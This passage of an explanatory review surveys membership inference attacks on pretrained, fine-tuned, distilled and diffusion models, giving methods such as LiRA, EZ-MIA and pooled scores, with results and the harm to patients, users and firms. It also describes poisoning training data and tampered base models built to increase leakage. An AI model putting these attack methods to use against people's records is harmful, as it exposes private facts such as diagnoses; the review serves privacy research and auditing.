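Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The loss threshold, zlib, Min-K% and a comparison with slightly altered copies of the text needed no reference model, while the fifth attack used another public model as the reference. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On a sample of the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.558, and the loss threshold had 0.513. Of the seven kinds of text they tested separately, only computer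 code gave an AUC above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues traced these results to the way builders pretrain models. They attacked saved copies of the models from different points in training, using text each copy had just been trained on. The AUC rose quickly over the first few thousand updates, then declined as the models went through more data. They explain that a model early in training has many weights relative to the little text it has been trained on, so it can fit that text closely, but it generalizes better as the text accumulates. Pythia's builders made only about one pass over their data, but in another family of models, trained repeatedly on parts of the web-text collection C4, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

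Overlap between texts makes membership inference even harder. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out medical paper also occurred in the training data, so the model had in effect been trained on much of the paper.

The attacks also missed texts that carried nearly the same information as a member. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of a member's tokens with similar ones, thresholds that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members flagged only 2% to 8% of the edited texts. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' attack on their fine-tuned model almost always flagged naturally occurring near-duplicates. Automatic substitutions probably make a text read oddly and so raise its loss, whereas a newspaper's second version of an article still reads well.

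### Attacks with 128 reference models

Duan and colleagues used attacks that took little compute, so their results left open whether the models leaked little or the attacks were too weak to detect the leakage. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with LiRA, a stronger attack that compares the target model with many models trained with and without the record. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the final version of their paper on massive datasets, they trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models on C4, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each.

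Reusing the reference models saved compute. Each experiment drew twice as many examples as one model would train on and trained every model on a random half. Each example was therefore in the training data of about 64 of the 128 reference models but not the rest, so the same set of models could be used to test millions of examples. More reference models would not have helped much. In a trial with a 140-million-weight model, going from 128 to 256 models trained with the record raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

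Hayes and colleagues first trained models in the usual way, making one pass over the data and using about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a training budget.

| Weights | Training examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
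| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat random guessing at every model size, so the first premise, read literally, holds for these models. But the attack never reached 0.7, even though the attacker knew the architecture and training recipe, could draw on the same pool of data, and could do 128 extra training runs.

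The table shows no steady trend with size, and some of the variation may have other causes. In another experiment, a 140-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass over the same amount of data. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.573 and 0.678 to chance differences between runs and a different learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

### Size, repetition and order

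Model size had a clearer effect when the amount of training data was fixed. When every model was trained on 8.3 million examples, the share of members that LiRA identified at a given false positive rate rose steadily with the number of weights. Larger models therefore seem to retain more about each example, but in practice developers also train them on more examples, which has the opposite effect.

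More training data sometimes increased leakage. When Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models on between 50,000 and 10 million examples, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million examples and was below 0.7 at both extremes. A single pass through 50,000 examples updates the model only a few hundred times, so it has probably learned too little to leak much.

Repeating the training data had a much larger effect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model once on a full dataset and another of the same size twice on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. The second model's AUC was only 0.628 after its first pass, so the smaller dataset alone made almost no difference. Over ten passes through 7 million examples, the 140-million-weight model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. With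 about half a million examples, its AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect by the thirteenth pass.

For the 44-million-weight model, the second pass made members easier to rank above non-members overall, but it did not let the attack identify more of them with high confidence. The true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not improve.

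Pretraining data also contains unplanned repetition, because the web is full of copies. When Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates from C4, the dataset shrank by about 4% and the AUC went from 0.683 to 0.680. But an average over all examples can't show much about copied ones if few examples have copies. Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition directly in their OLMo 2 experiment, in which a coin flip decided which document of each matched pair went into the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, they identified 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The rates for repeated papers are rough, since each rests on only about 100 pairs, but the difference between one copy and eight is large.

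Leakage also depends on when in training the model encountered an example. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA identified examples from the last part of training more often than earlier ones, which suggests that the model gradually forgets what it trained on first. Banaei and colleagues could track this forgetting over time. They inserted their documents into the final 50 billion tokens of training, after their model had already trained on 4 trillion, and scored every document at 24 points during that stage, on both their model and the Allen Institute's original.

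By the end of the stage, a single exposure had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token relative to its held-out partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect on documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates was 0.084 soon after insertion, but only 21% of it survived to the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the effect started at 0.022 and 82% survived. Both groups finished at about 0.018.

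The two groups ended up level because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage. Early documents changed the model more, but later training overwrote more of that change. Someone who looked only at the finished model would have concluded that it forgot nothing. In the experiments of Hayes and colleagues, the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak, so the last examples could still change the model considerably. That may be why late examples stood out in their models but not in OLMo 2.

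Later training the models as assistants did not remove the traces either. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full recipe for this training, 89% of the average effect remained. But the documents became harder to tell apart, and the AUC with the near-ideal reference fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Exposed records behind a low average

Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attack that does little better than guessing on average can still expose a few people completely. Even a tiny share of a pretraining set can be a large number of documents, since 0.1% of a billion is a million.

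Exposure also differs greatly between kinds of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind at a 1% false positive rate, they identified 52% of the training posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers used in training. Training had raised the log-probability of both by nearly the same amount. The posts were easier to identify because their scores varied less, so a small shift could separate members from non-members.

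The attacker needs a very good reference model to exploit this. The attack with separate thresholds identified only 2.8% of all members when the reference was the public checkpoint from just before the final stage, compared with 16.5% with the near-ideal reference.

Hayes and colleagues found that their most vulnerable examples tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words. To test whether the same examples would be vulnerable after retraining, they trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same half-million examples, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the data. The AUC stayed near 0.752. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack flagged about 18% of the members for roughly half of the models and missed them for the rest.

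Hayes and colleagues compare such decisions to coin flips and argue that even a correct one gives no reliable knowledge about the record, which may go too far. If LiRA flags a record half the time when it is a member and 2% of the time when it isn't (the average rate for non-members), a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 25. The instability matters more to a builder who wants to know who is at risk. Two training runs on identical data can expose different people, so testing one model does not show whose records the next one will reveal.

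Extraction tests can't identify these people either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that LiRA found most vulnerable in a 140-million-weight model, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed how likely it was to produce the next 50. They found no correlation between vulnerability to LiRA and the risk of extraction. To see why, suppose training on a text reliably lowers its loss per token from 3.2 to 3.0. An attacker with good reference models may well detect the change, but the probability that the model writes the next 50 tokens correctly is still only e^(−3.0 × 50), or e^(−150), which is too low for anyone to extract them.

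### Pooling weak signals

An attacker who has many texts that were either all in the training data or all left out can combine the evidence from them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, did this in three steps:

1. They split each document into passages short enough for the model to read at once and computed ten simple scores for each passage, using loss, zlib and Min-K%.
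2. They combined the ten scores into one, with weights learned from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members.
3. They tested whether the passages as a group scored higher than passages from known non-members.

Membership inference against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, tested on text from scientific papers, had an AUC of 0.501 for single sentences and about 0.53 for passages. The AUC rose to 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers.

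Pooling helps because the noise in the scores averages out while the small difference between members and non-members stays. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the AUC for n passages is

AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where AUC₁ is the AUC for one passage and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.53 for one passage becomes 0.77 for 100 passages and 0.95 for 500. If AUC₁ is exactly 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(AUC₁) is zero and no amount of text helps.

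Puerto and colleagues ran into this limit. Pooling helped little when the AUC for single passages was below about 0.51, and collections of 500 code files had an AUC of 0.497. Collections of 500 Hacker News discussions had an average AUC of 0.709, but the standard deviation across repeats of the experiment was 0.34. They repeatedly sampled their collections from a limited set of documents, so pooling would also have amplified any chance difference between the members and non-members in that set, which may explain some of the spread.

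Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning documents at random. They could catch few individual documents, but with the near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to give a statistical test an 80% chance of detecting that their model had trained on the inserted documents. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint.

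The test requires non-members that are comparable to the texts being tested. Training on the inserted papers had made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general, so even papers it had never seen looked like members when compared with other kinds of text. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 such papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, an error that adding more papers would not have corrected.

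Pooling is therefore most useful to someone like a publisher, who has thousands of articles and may also have unpublished drafts to compare them with. An attacker could also use it against a person who has written many posts on one site, if the model's builder took either all of the posts or none. The attacker would also need similar posts that were certainly not in the training data.

### Larger open models

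The largest model Hayes and colleagues studied had 1 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 published attacks on the OLMo 2 family, which has public training data and models of up to 32 billion weights. The study matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words could not separate the two groups.

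No attack had an average AUC above 0.68. The best attack that needed no labelled examples was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest. The average AUC of these label-free attacks rose from 0.56 for the model with 1 billion weights to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. On text from the main pretraining stage, the best attack of any kind averaged 0.61.

GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, was far more exposed than the other text. OLMo 2's builders used it in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.88 on it, and the zlib attack reached 0.99 on the 32-billion-weight model. Results were similar for the newer OLMo 3 models.

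The format of the problems may explain this. They are short and rigidly structured, as are many of the Stack Exchange posts that Banaei and colleagues found so easy to detect as training data. The subject alone does not explain it, because ordinary web pages about maths gave an AUC of only 0.57. Duplication does not explain it either, because general web text appeared about nine times per member and gave 0.62, while another set of curated maths problems appeared only 1.5 times per member and gave 0.74. The problems do not identify anyone, but if their format exposes them, short and uniform personal records such as appointment letters could be exposed in the same way.

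The other AUCs in OLMo-Detect may be somewhat too high because Shi and colleagues did not match members and non-members on how hard they were for the model to predict. When Banaei and colleagues matched their texts this way, zlib's AUC was 0.517. Difficulty is less likely to explain the AUC on GSM8K, where the non-members were held-out problems from the same collection.

### Models with secret training data

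None of these experiments tested the largest commercial models, whose builders do not publish their training data. Without a list of members and non-members, outside researchers can't tell whether an attack on such a model has worked. If they guess membership from publication dates, a method that only searches the text for dates can pass the test.

Attacks are also harder to carry out. Running LiRA as Hayes and colleagues did would mean training 128 models like the target, which is infeasible when training even one takes a leading company's resources. An attack can still work fairly well with a single good reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a model trained on the same data in a different order gave an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.767 for the near-ideal reference. But an attacker who doesn't know the training data can't train such a model, and the public checkpoint gave only 0.603.

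Extrapolating from the small models is also risky. Hayes and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per weight, whereas the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights had trained on about 4,000 per weight before its final stage. Training on more text per weight should leave less trace of each document, but more weights, more copies of a document and repeated use of selected data should leave more. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out in the largest models, and the levelling-off that Shi and colleagues saw at 32 billion weights is a single result from one model family.

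Poor results from known attacks also don't rule out a better attack that finds more. Banaei and colleagues tested only attacks that read token probabilities. They did not test attacks that use gradients or the model's internal activity, which would be possible if the weights leaked. The training documents they tested came from the last 50 billion tokens of training, so the results are weak evidence about documents from the 4 trillion tokens before that.

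The builders of commercial models could measure much of this leakage themselves, because they know what is in their data and can leave out randomly chosen documents to serve as non-members. Banaei and colleagues reran the final stage of their small model's training on 16 graphics processors. A builder could avoid even that rerun by holding the documents out of the original run, but without a second model for comparison it would have to rely on the weaker attacks.

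## Leakage from fine-tuned, distilled and image models

The best evidence that models leak membership comes from fine-tuned language models. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2, an open Meta model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 passages of news text. Their attack identified 99% of those passages at a false positive rate of 1%. By comparison, Banaei and colleagues identified at most 16.5% of documents used once in pretraining.

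### Small datasets and repeated passes

The 10,000 passages came to 1.28 million tokens, so Llama-2 had more than 5,000 weights for every token of fine-tuning text. The pretrained models that Hayes and colleagues studied had about 20 tokens for every weight. With so many weights for so little text, a fine-tuned model can fit each record closely, like the early checkpoints that Duan and colleagues attacked. Each record also makes up a larger share of the training, and little or no later training overwrites its effect.

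Repeated passes over the training data increase leakage, but a model can leak after a single pass. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on news articles, their attack identified 54% of members after one pass and 90% after three. Models leaked even when they were trained carefully. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text.

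Attackers can also often compare a fine-tuned model with the model it was built from. The hospital in the running example probably started from a public model, which anyone can download to check how it scored the patient's note before fine-tuning. Someone attacking a pretrained model usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

### Attacks that compare a model with its public base

The attack by Ilić and colleagues, EZ-MIA, needs token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and its base model. It involves no training, and each record takes one run through each model. The attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning that its top prediction was some other token. For each of these it computes the change that fine-tuning made:

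δₜ = log p_tuned(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_base(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text.

The reason for ignoring correct predictions is that training usually changes them less. Each training step pushes up the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. The push is therefore near its maximum for a token at 0.02 and very small for one at 0.95. Suppose the patient's note mentions a cancelled ferry, and the hospital's model predicts "appointment" after "cancelled". Fine-tuning on the note might raise the probability of "ferry" from 0.001 to 0.01. The model would still predict the wrong word, but the tenfold increase is evidence that it was trained on the note.

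Ilić and colleagues checked this explanation on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. Where the model's top prediction was wrong, fine-tuning had moved the correct token up the model's ranking 69% of the time for members and 52% for non-members. Where the top prediction was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

Across three datasets, the EZ-MIA attack identified 39% to 83% of the members in GPT-2's fine-tuning data at a 1% false positive rate, while a plain loss threshold identified 2% to 6%. On fully fine-tuned Llama-2, EZ-MIA identified 98% of members even at a 0.1% false positive rate.

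If one in a thousand of the hospital's patients attends the HIV clinic, a positive result at those error rates would raise the probability that a given patient's note was in the training data from 0.1% to about 50%. But clinical notes share templates, and near-duplicates would raise the false positive rate. The attack also made more mistakes on short texts. In one test, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

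Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) also compared the fine-tuned model with its base in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, but over short stretches of text. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts and measured how far this lowered the loss on each token. The average drop was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. A few tokens had far larger drops, but these were mostly terms common throughout the dataset, so their loss fell about as much in non-members.

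Such terms can easily hide a difference of 0.062. In a note of 100 tokens, a single drug name whose loss falls by 8 raises the average drop by 0.08. Chen and colleagues therefore slide windows of several lengths along the text and compare the two models' losses in each window. The score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. A drug name can then affect only the windows that contain it, however much its loss falls.

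On eleven datasets, this attack had an average AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The best of thirteen earlier attacks had an AUC of 0.754 and identified 5.2%. Chen and colleagues did not compare their attack with EZ-MIA, but their data suggest that the same kind of token reveals membership. Members and non-members differed most on tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, and the loss on those tokens rose less for members.

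### In-context probing

In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that needs no second model as a reference. It relies on language models predicting a text better when a similar example comes before it. The example can help a lot if the model hasn't trained on a particular question and answer, but adds little if it has.

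The attacker measures the probability the model assigns to the answer with and without an example placed before it, tries several examples, and keeps the largest increase. A small increase suggests membership. The examples can come from a public dataset, or the attacker can make them from the record itself, for instance by hiding some of the words in its answer. Hiding between 30% and 70% of the words worked best. When fewer were hidden, the example revealed the answer for both members and non-members, and when more were hidden, it hardly raised the probability for either.

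Lu and colleagues tested the attack on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned for two passes over HealthcareMagic, a collection of medical questions and answers. The attack's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.770 for a loss threshold, but it caught only 17.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If 10% of the tested records were members, about two thirds of the records it flagged would be members. On a dataset of news articles and summaries, the attack caught 51.8% of members.

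The basic version of the attack uses token probabilities. Lu and colleagues also built a version for services that return only text. It estimates the probabilities from how close the model's predicted words are in meaning to the real ones, and its AUC on the medical data was 0.914. The attack's success depends on how well the target model learns from examples in its prompt. It identified only 12.2% of members in the same medical data against a Pythia model.

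### Low-rank adaptation

Many builders avoid changing all of a model's weights because it takes too much memory. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a square matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA uses

W + B·A

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million.

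With fewer numbers to adjust, the model has less room to store details of individual records. Ilić and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune three models on the same news dataset, then attacked them with EZ-MIA. The table gives the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
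| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced leakage at every model size, but least for the largest model. The protection also varied widely with the data. On AG News, a collection of short news items, EZ-MIA identified 46.7% of members in a Llama-2 model trained with LoRA, a higher share than in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

These experiments used a single LoRA rank, 16. Lu and colleagues found that doubling the rank from 32 to 64 increased leakage. The AUC of their attack rose from 0.698 to 0.771 when it used examples made from the record itself, and from 0.802 to 0.813 when it used examples from a public dataset. A developer who chooses a higher rank to get a better model may therefore lose some of the protection.

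### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. *Leaky Students* studied a form in which the student writes its own answers. The teacher, which also has the correct answer from the training record, gives the probabilities it would have assigned at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. The student never receives the correct answer, and training never directly raises that answer's probability.

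A hospital might hope to protect its records through distillation, by giving the teacher its doctors' confidential annotations and the student only a description of each case. The annotations would seem safe if tested with a loss threshold. On a student trained on maths problems, the loss on the correct answers gave an AUC of 0.516, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The membership signal turned out to be in the text that the student itself produces. The attack in *Leaky Students* has four steps:

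1. The attacker trains eight reference models with the same method on similar data, leaving out the records to be tested.
2. The attacker gives the student a record's question and correct answer and has it write eight responses.
3. For every token in these responses, the attacker takes the log-probability under the student and subtracts the highest log-probability under any of the eight reference models.
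4. The attacker averages these differences, counting negative ones at only 4% of their size. A high average suggests membership.

In the maths experiment, the student assigned a higher probability than every reference model to only 7% of tokens. About 83% of the tokens where its lead was largest came from members' responses. The small weight on negative differences corrects for tokens on which all the models disagree widely, because one model can lead the others by chance on those tokens.

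The study tested five student models on each of three tasks. The table gives averages over the five, first for an attacker who can read token probabilities and then for one who sees only text.

| Task | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | AUC, text only | Members caught, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 45% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Medical questions | 0.87 | 50% | 0.75 | 26% |
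| Programming | 0.86 | 44% | 0.72 | 22% |

The training sets were small, with 512 maths problems, 8,339 programming problems and 16,384 medical questions. The training budgets allowed for roughly four to eight passes over them. The main attack also assumes that the attacker has access to the student's base model, the teacher, the training recipe and similar data. When the reference models were trained on a different public collection of maths problems, the average AUC for mathematics fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The text-only attack needed about 4,000 to 8,200 scoring queries per record.

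EZ-MIA and the window-based attack did little better than guessing on most of these models, because both rely on changes in the correct answer's probability. A builder who tested a distilled model with only those attacks would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

*Leaky Students* also tested LoRA as a defence on one student model. For medical questions, LoRA lowered the attack's AUC from 0.97 to 0.79 and the share of members caught from 74% to 27%. But distillation also improved the student's medical exam score by only 2.5 percentage points with LoRA, compared with 4.0 with full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the share of members caught fell from 42% to 10%, while the improvement fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points. Part of LoRA's protection may therefore come from the model learning less overall. Only the version with differential privacy brought the attack close to chance.

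### Training on millions of examples

Most of these experiments used at most about 16,000 records, but companies often use millions of examples to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested attacks at that scale on three stages of the later training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 2.15 million example answers. The second used 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on 170,000 prompts.

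Zhang and colleagues compared 250 members with 250 randomly chosen, held-out non-members for each of four subjects at every stage. The best of thirteen attacks had an average AUC of 0.558 across stages and subjects, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That average covers stages with very different results. The best attack, Min-K%++, had an average AUC of 0.66 on supervised fine-tuning data, 0.52 on the answer pairs and 0.50 on the reinforcement learning prompts. None of the thirteen attacks used a reference model, but in a separate test Zhang and colleagues gave some of them the base model for comparison. The simpler Min-K% then had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.85 on the four subjects in the supervised data, so membership was still detectable even with 2.15 million examples.

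Larger datasets generally leaked less, however. A loss threshold had an average AUC of 0.79 with 10,000 examples, which fell to 0.66 with 400,000 and 0.62 with 1 million. Using the base model as a reference raised the AUC to 0.89 with 100,000 examples and 0.70 with 1 million, and it remained at 0.70 with the full 2.15 million.

*WildTrace* therefore tempers the earlier results for companies that train assistants on millions of examples, but less so for hospitals. Ronaghi and colleagues used 378,035 notes for their clinical model, and many organizations have far fewer records. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test LiRA, EZ-MIA or the window-based attack, so stronger attacks might find more leakage.

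The results for the two later stages are even less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on text that the models generated, but without reference models trained on similar data. In *Leaky Students*, such reference models made the attack more effective. For one maths model, comparing generated text with the base model gave an AUC of 0.513, while comparing it with the average of the trained reference models gave 0.853. Reinforcement learning might leave a similar trace that simpler attacks miss.

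As with pretraining data, later training reduced leakage only slightly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples and then trained it through the other two stages. The membership inference AUC on those examples fell from 0.857 to 0.844.

### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, the builder takes a real image x, adds a random noise pattern ε, and has the model predict ε from the noisy result. The loss is the squared error of this prediction:

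loss(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where t is the amount of noise, xₜ is the image with that much noise added, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. Training reduces this error directly for the images in the training data, so the error plays the same role as a language model's loss on text. An attacker who has the weights can add noise to a candidate image, check how well the model predicts the noise, and flag the image if the error is low.

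The attacker repeats this with many patterns and amounts of noise because a single measurement is unreliable. When xₜ is almost pure noise, little of the image is left for the model to recognize.

The best-known early evidence that image generators leak training data comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and produced 500 images from each. They looked for captions that repeatedly gave nearly the same picture, which suggests that the model is reproducing a stored image. An automatic comparison with the training data confirmed 94 copies, some of them photographs of identifiable people. The copies were a small share of the targeted images, which were already the most likely to be memorized, but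 they showed that image generators do not always produce new pictures.

Later attacks need less access. Lu and colleagues describe an attack by Pang and Wang (2025) on fine-tuned diffusion models, in which the attacker can see the model's outputs but not its probabilities. The attacker has the model reconstruct a candidate image and compares the result with the original, because reconstructions of training images tend to be much closer. Other researchers have attacked models that take images as input and produce text. These models don't predict tokens for the image itself, so the attacker has the model describe the image and measures its confidence in the words.

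Classifiers can also be generative. An ordinary classifier learns only the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier models the input as well, and its log-probability for a labelled record has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Training an ordinary classifier raises only the first term for members, whereas training a generative classifier raises both. The second term covers every word of a note or every pixel of an image, so an attacker who can read the full score has more evidence of membership. This is a reason to expect generative classifiers to leak more.

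### Synthetic data

Organizations that can't share real records sometimes train a generator on them and share its output. The usual argument is that this synthetic data protects privacy because no real record is released. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption for records of people's movements. Such records are hard to anonymize. Earlier research found that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of people.

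Bouras and colleagues first reviewed papers on representative generators of movement data. The papers on diffusion models and variational autoencoders contained no privacy tests. A few papers on generative adversarial networks did, but none included a membership attack.

They then attacked four generators with full access to the weights. For two diffusion models trained on taxi routes from Chengdu, they used the error in predicting noise, averaged over 50 random noise levels. For two adversarial networks, they used the confidence of the discriminator, the part that learns to tell real data from generated data. The attack on MoveSim, one of the adversarial networks, had an AUC of 0.70. The other three attacks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

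MoveSim alone shows that a generator of synthetic data can leak membership. The other three results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The attack on the diffusion models was equivalent to a plain loss threshold, with no reference model to correct for routes that are easy to predict. On text, that correction can change the result substantially. For Llama-2 trained with LoRA on news articles, a loss threshold had an AUC of 0.58 and EZ-MIA had 0.84. Bouras and colleagues also reported only AUCs, which can hide a few highly exposed people.

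The attack on MoveSim doesn't prove that publishing its synthetic routes would expose anyone, because an organization could keep the model and its discriminator private. But an attacker may not need access to either, since the LOGAN attacks also worked with generated images alone. A generator can also output a near-copy of a real record, as Stable Diffusion did, and publishing that output would reveal the record.

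A synthetic dataset can still leak membership, and the risk depends on how closely the generator follows individual records. A hospital that wanted to publish synthetic notes could test for this by keeping some randomly chosen real notes out of the generator's training data. If the synthetic notes resembled the training notes more closely than the held-out ones, they would be leaking membership. The hospital would also have to check its most unusual patients separately.

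## What attackers gain and who is harmed

The argument's second premise is that membership leakage does harm. How much an attacker learns depends mainly on how the model's builder chose the training data, because membership reveals only what the members have in common.

### Sources of training data

When a large generative model contains someone's data, it is usually because something by or about them was on the web. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes how builders copy public websites in bulk and license more text from companies such as Reddit. People seldom know that their data is used this way. The makers of MegaFace, a database of more than 4 million face images, took some of the images from old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019, New York Times reporters traced pictures of young children in the database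 to the people who had posted them, many of them parents. None of these people knew that companies were training face recognition on the pictures.

The parents had reason to object, but a membership attack would have done them little further harm. A stranger who already has a public photo or blog post learns almost nothing about its owner by confirming that a model trained on it, because developers try to collect as much of the public web as they can.

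Chatbot companies also train on their users' conversations. King and Saade co-wrote a study of six large American developers' privacy policies, and report that it found all six do this by default. At least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out. The training can include photos, voice recordings and documents that users upload, and many of the companies appear to keep chats indefinitely.

When a company trains a model on conversations with its chatbot, membership shows that somebody gave the text to that chatbot. This wouldn't matter for a recipe, but suppose an employer forbids staff to paste internal documents into chatbots, and a manager finds that a draft of a confidential memo was in the training data. If only one employee had that draft, the manager knows who broke the rule. The attack would be difficult, because these companies train on millions of examples and rarely release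 an earlier version of the model to compare with.

Fine-tuning on the records of clients or patients creates the clearest risk of harm. At the hospital in the running example, membership reveals a diagnosis, and in other fields it may reveal a business relationship. Suppose a firm that advises companies on bankruptcy fine-tunes a model on its clients' accounts. A supplier who has one company's accounts could use the model to find out that the company is a client.

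Membership inference sometimes harms the company that built the model. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* warns that membership can show competitors what data a company used to train its model. A publisher could use the same information as evidence that the company copied its articles, so the leak may help people whose work the company used.

Releasing the weights makes any of these exposures permanent. A hospital that offers its model through an API can limit queries or replace the model with one trained without a particular patient's notes. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the hospital can't take them back, and attackers can try methods invented after the release.

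### Planted data and tampered base models

An attacker who can influence training can make a model leak more. King and Saade note that planting even a small fraction of the training data, an attack known as poisoning, can make both membership inference and extraction more effective.

One general method is to plant records that contradict the target record, for example texts that start the same way but end differently. A model trained on the planted texts but not the real record predicts the real ending badly, while a model trained on both learns that ending as an exception and so has a lower loss on the record. In the invented example used to explain LiRA, the patient's note had an average loss of 2.0 when it was in the training data and 2.4 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If planted texts raised the second average to 3.0 and changed nothing else, the two loss distributions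 would hardly overlap.

For a hospital, a tampered base model is a more plausible danger than tampered training data, because outsiders can't easily add notes to its files the way they can edit web pages that model builders will later copy. Someone could publish a pretrained model with weights adjusted so that fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace of each record. A hospital that downloaded the model and fine-tuned it on patient records would then create the leak itself. King and Saade add that sophisticated tampering can even weaken differential privacy, but that prominent poisoning attacks have so far come mainly from academics and from testers hired to find weaknesses.

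### An audit of individual patients

The most detailed evidence on who is exposed comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026). Its models were diagnostic classifiers, not generative models.

The study used seven clinical datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
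| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Three eye diseases |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or no growth |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

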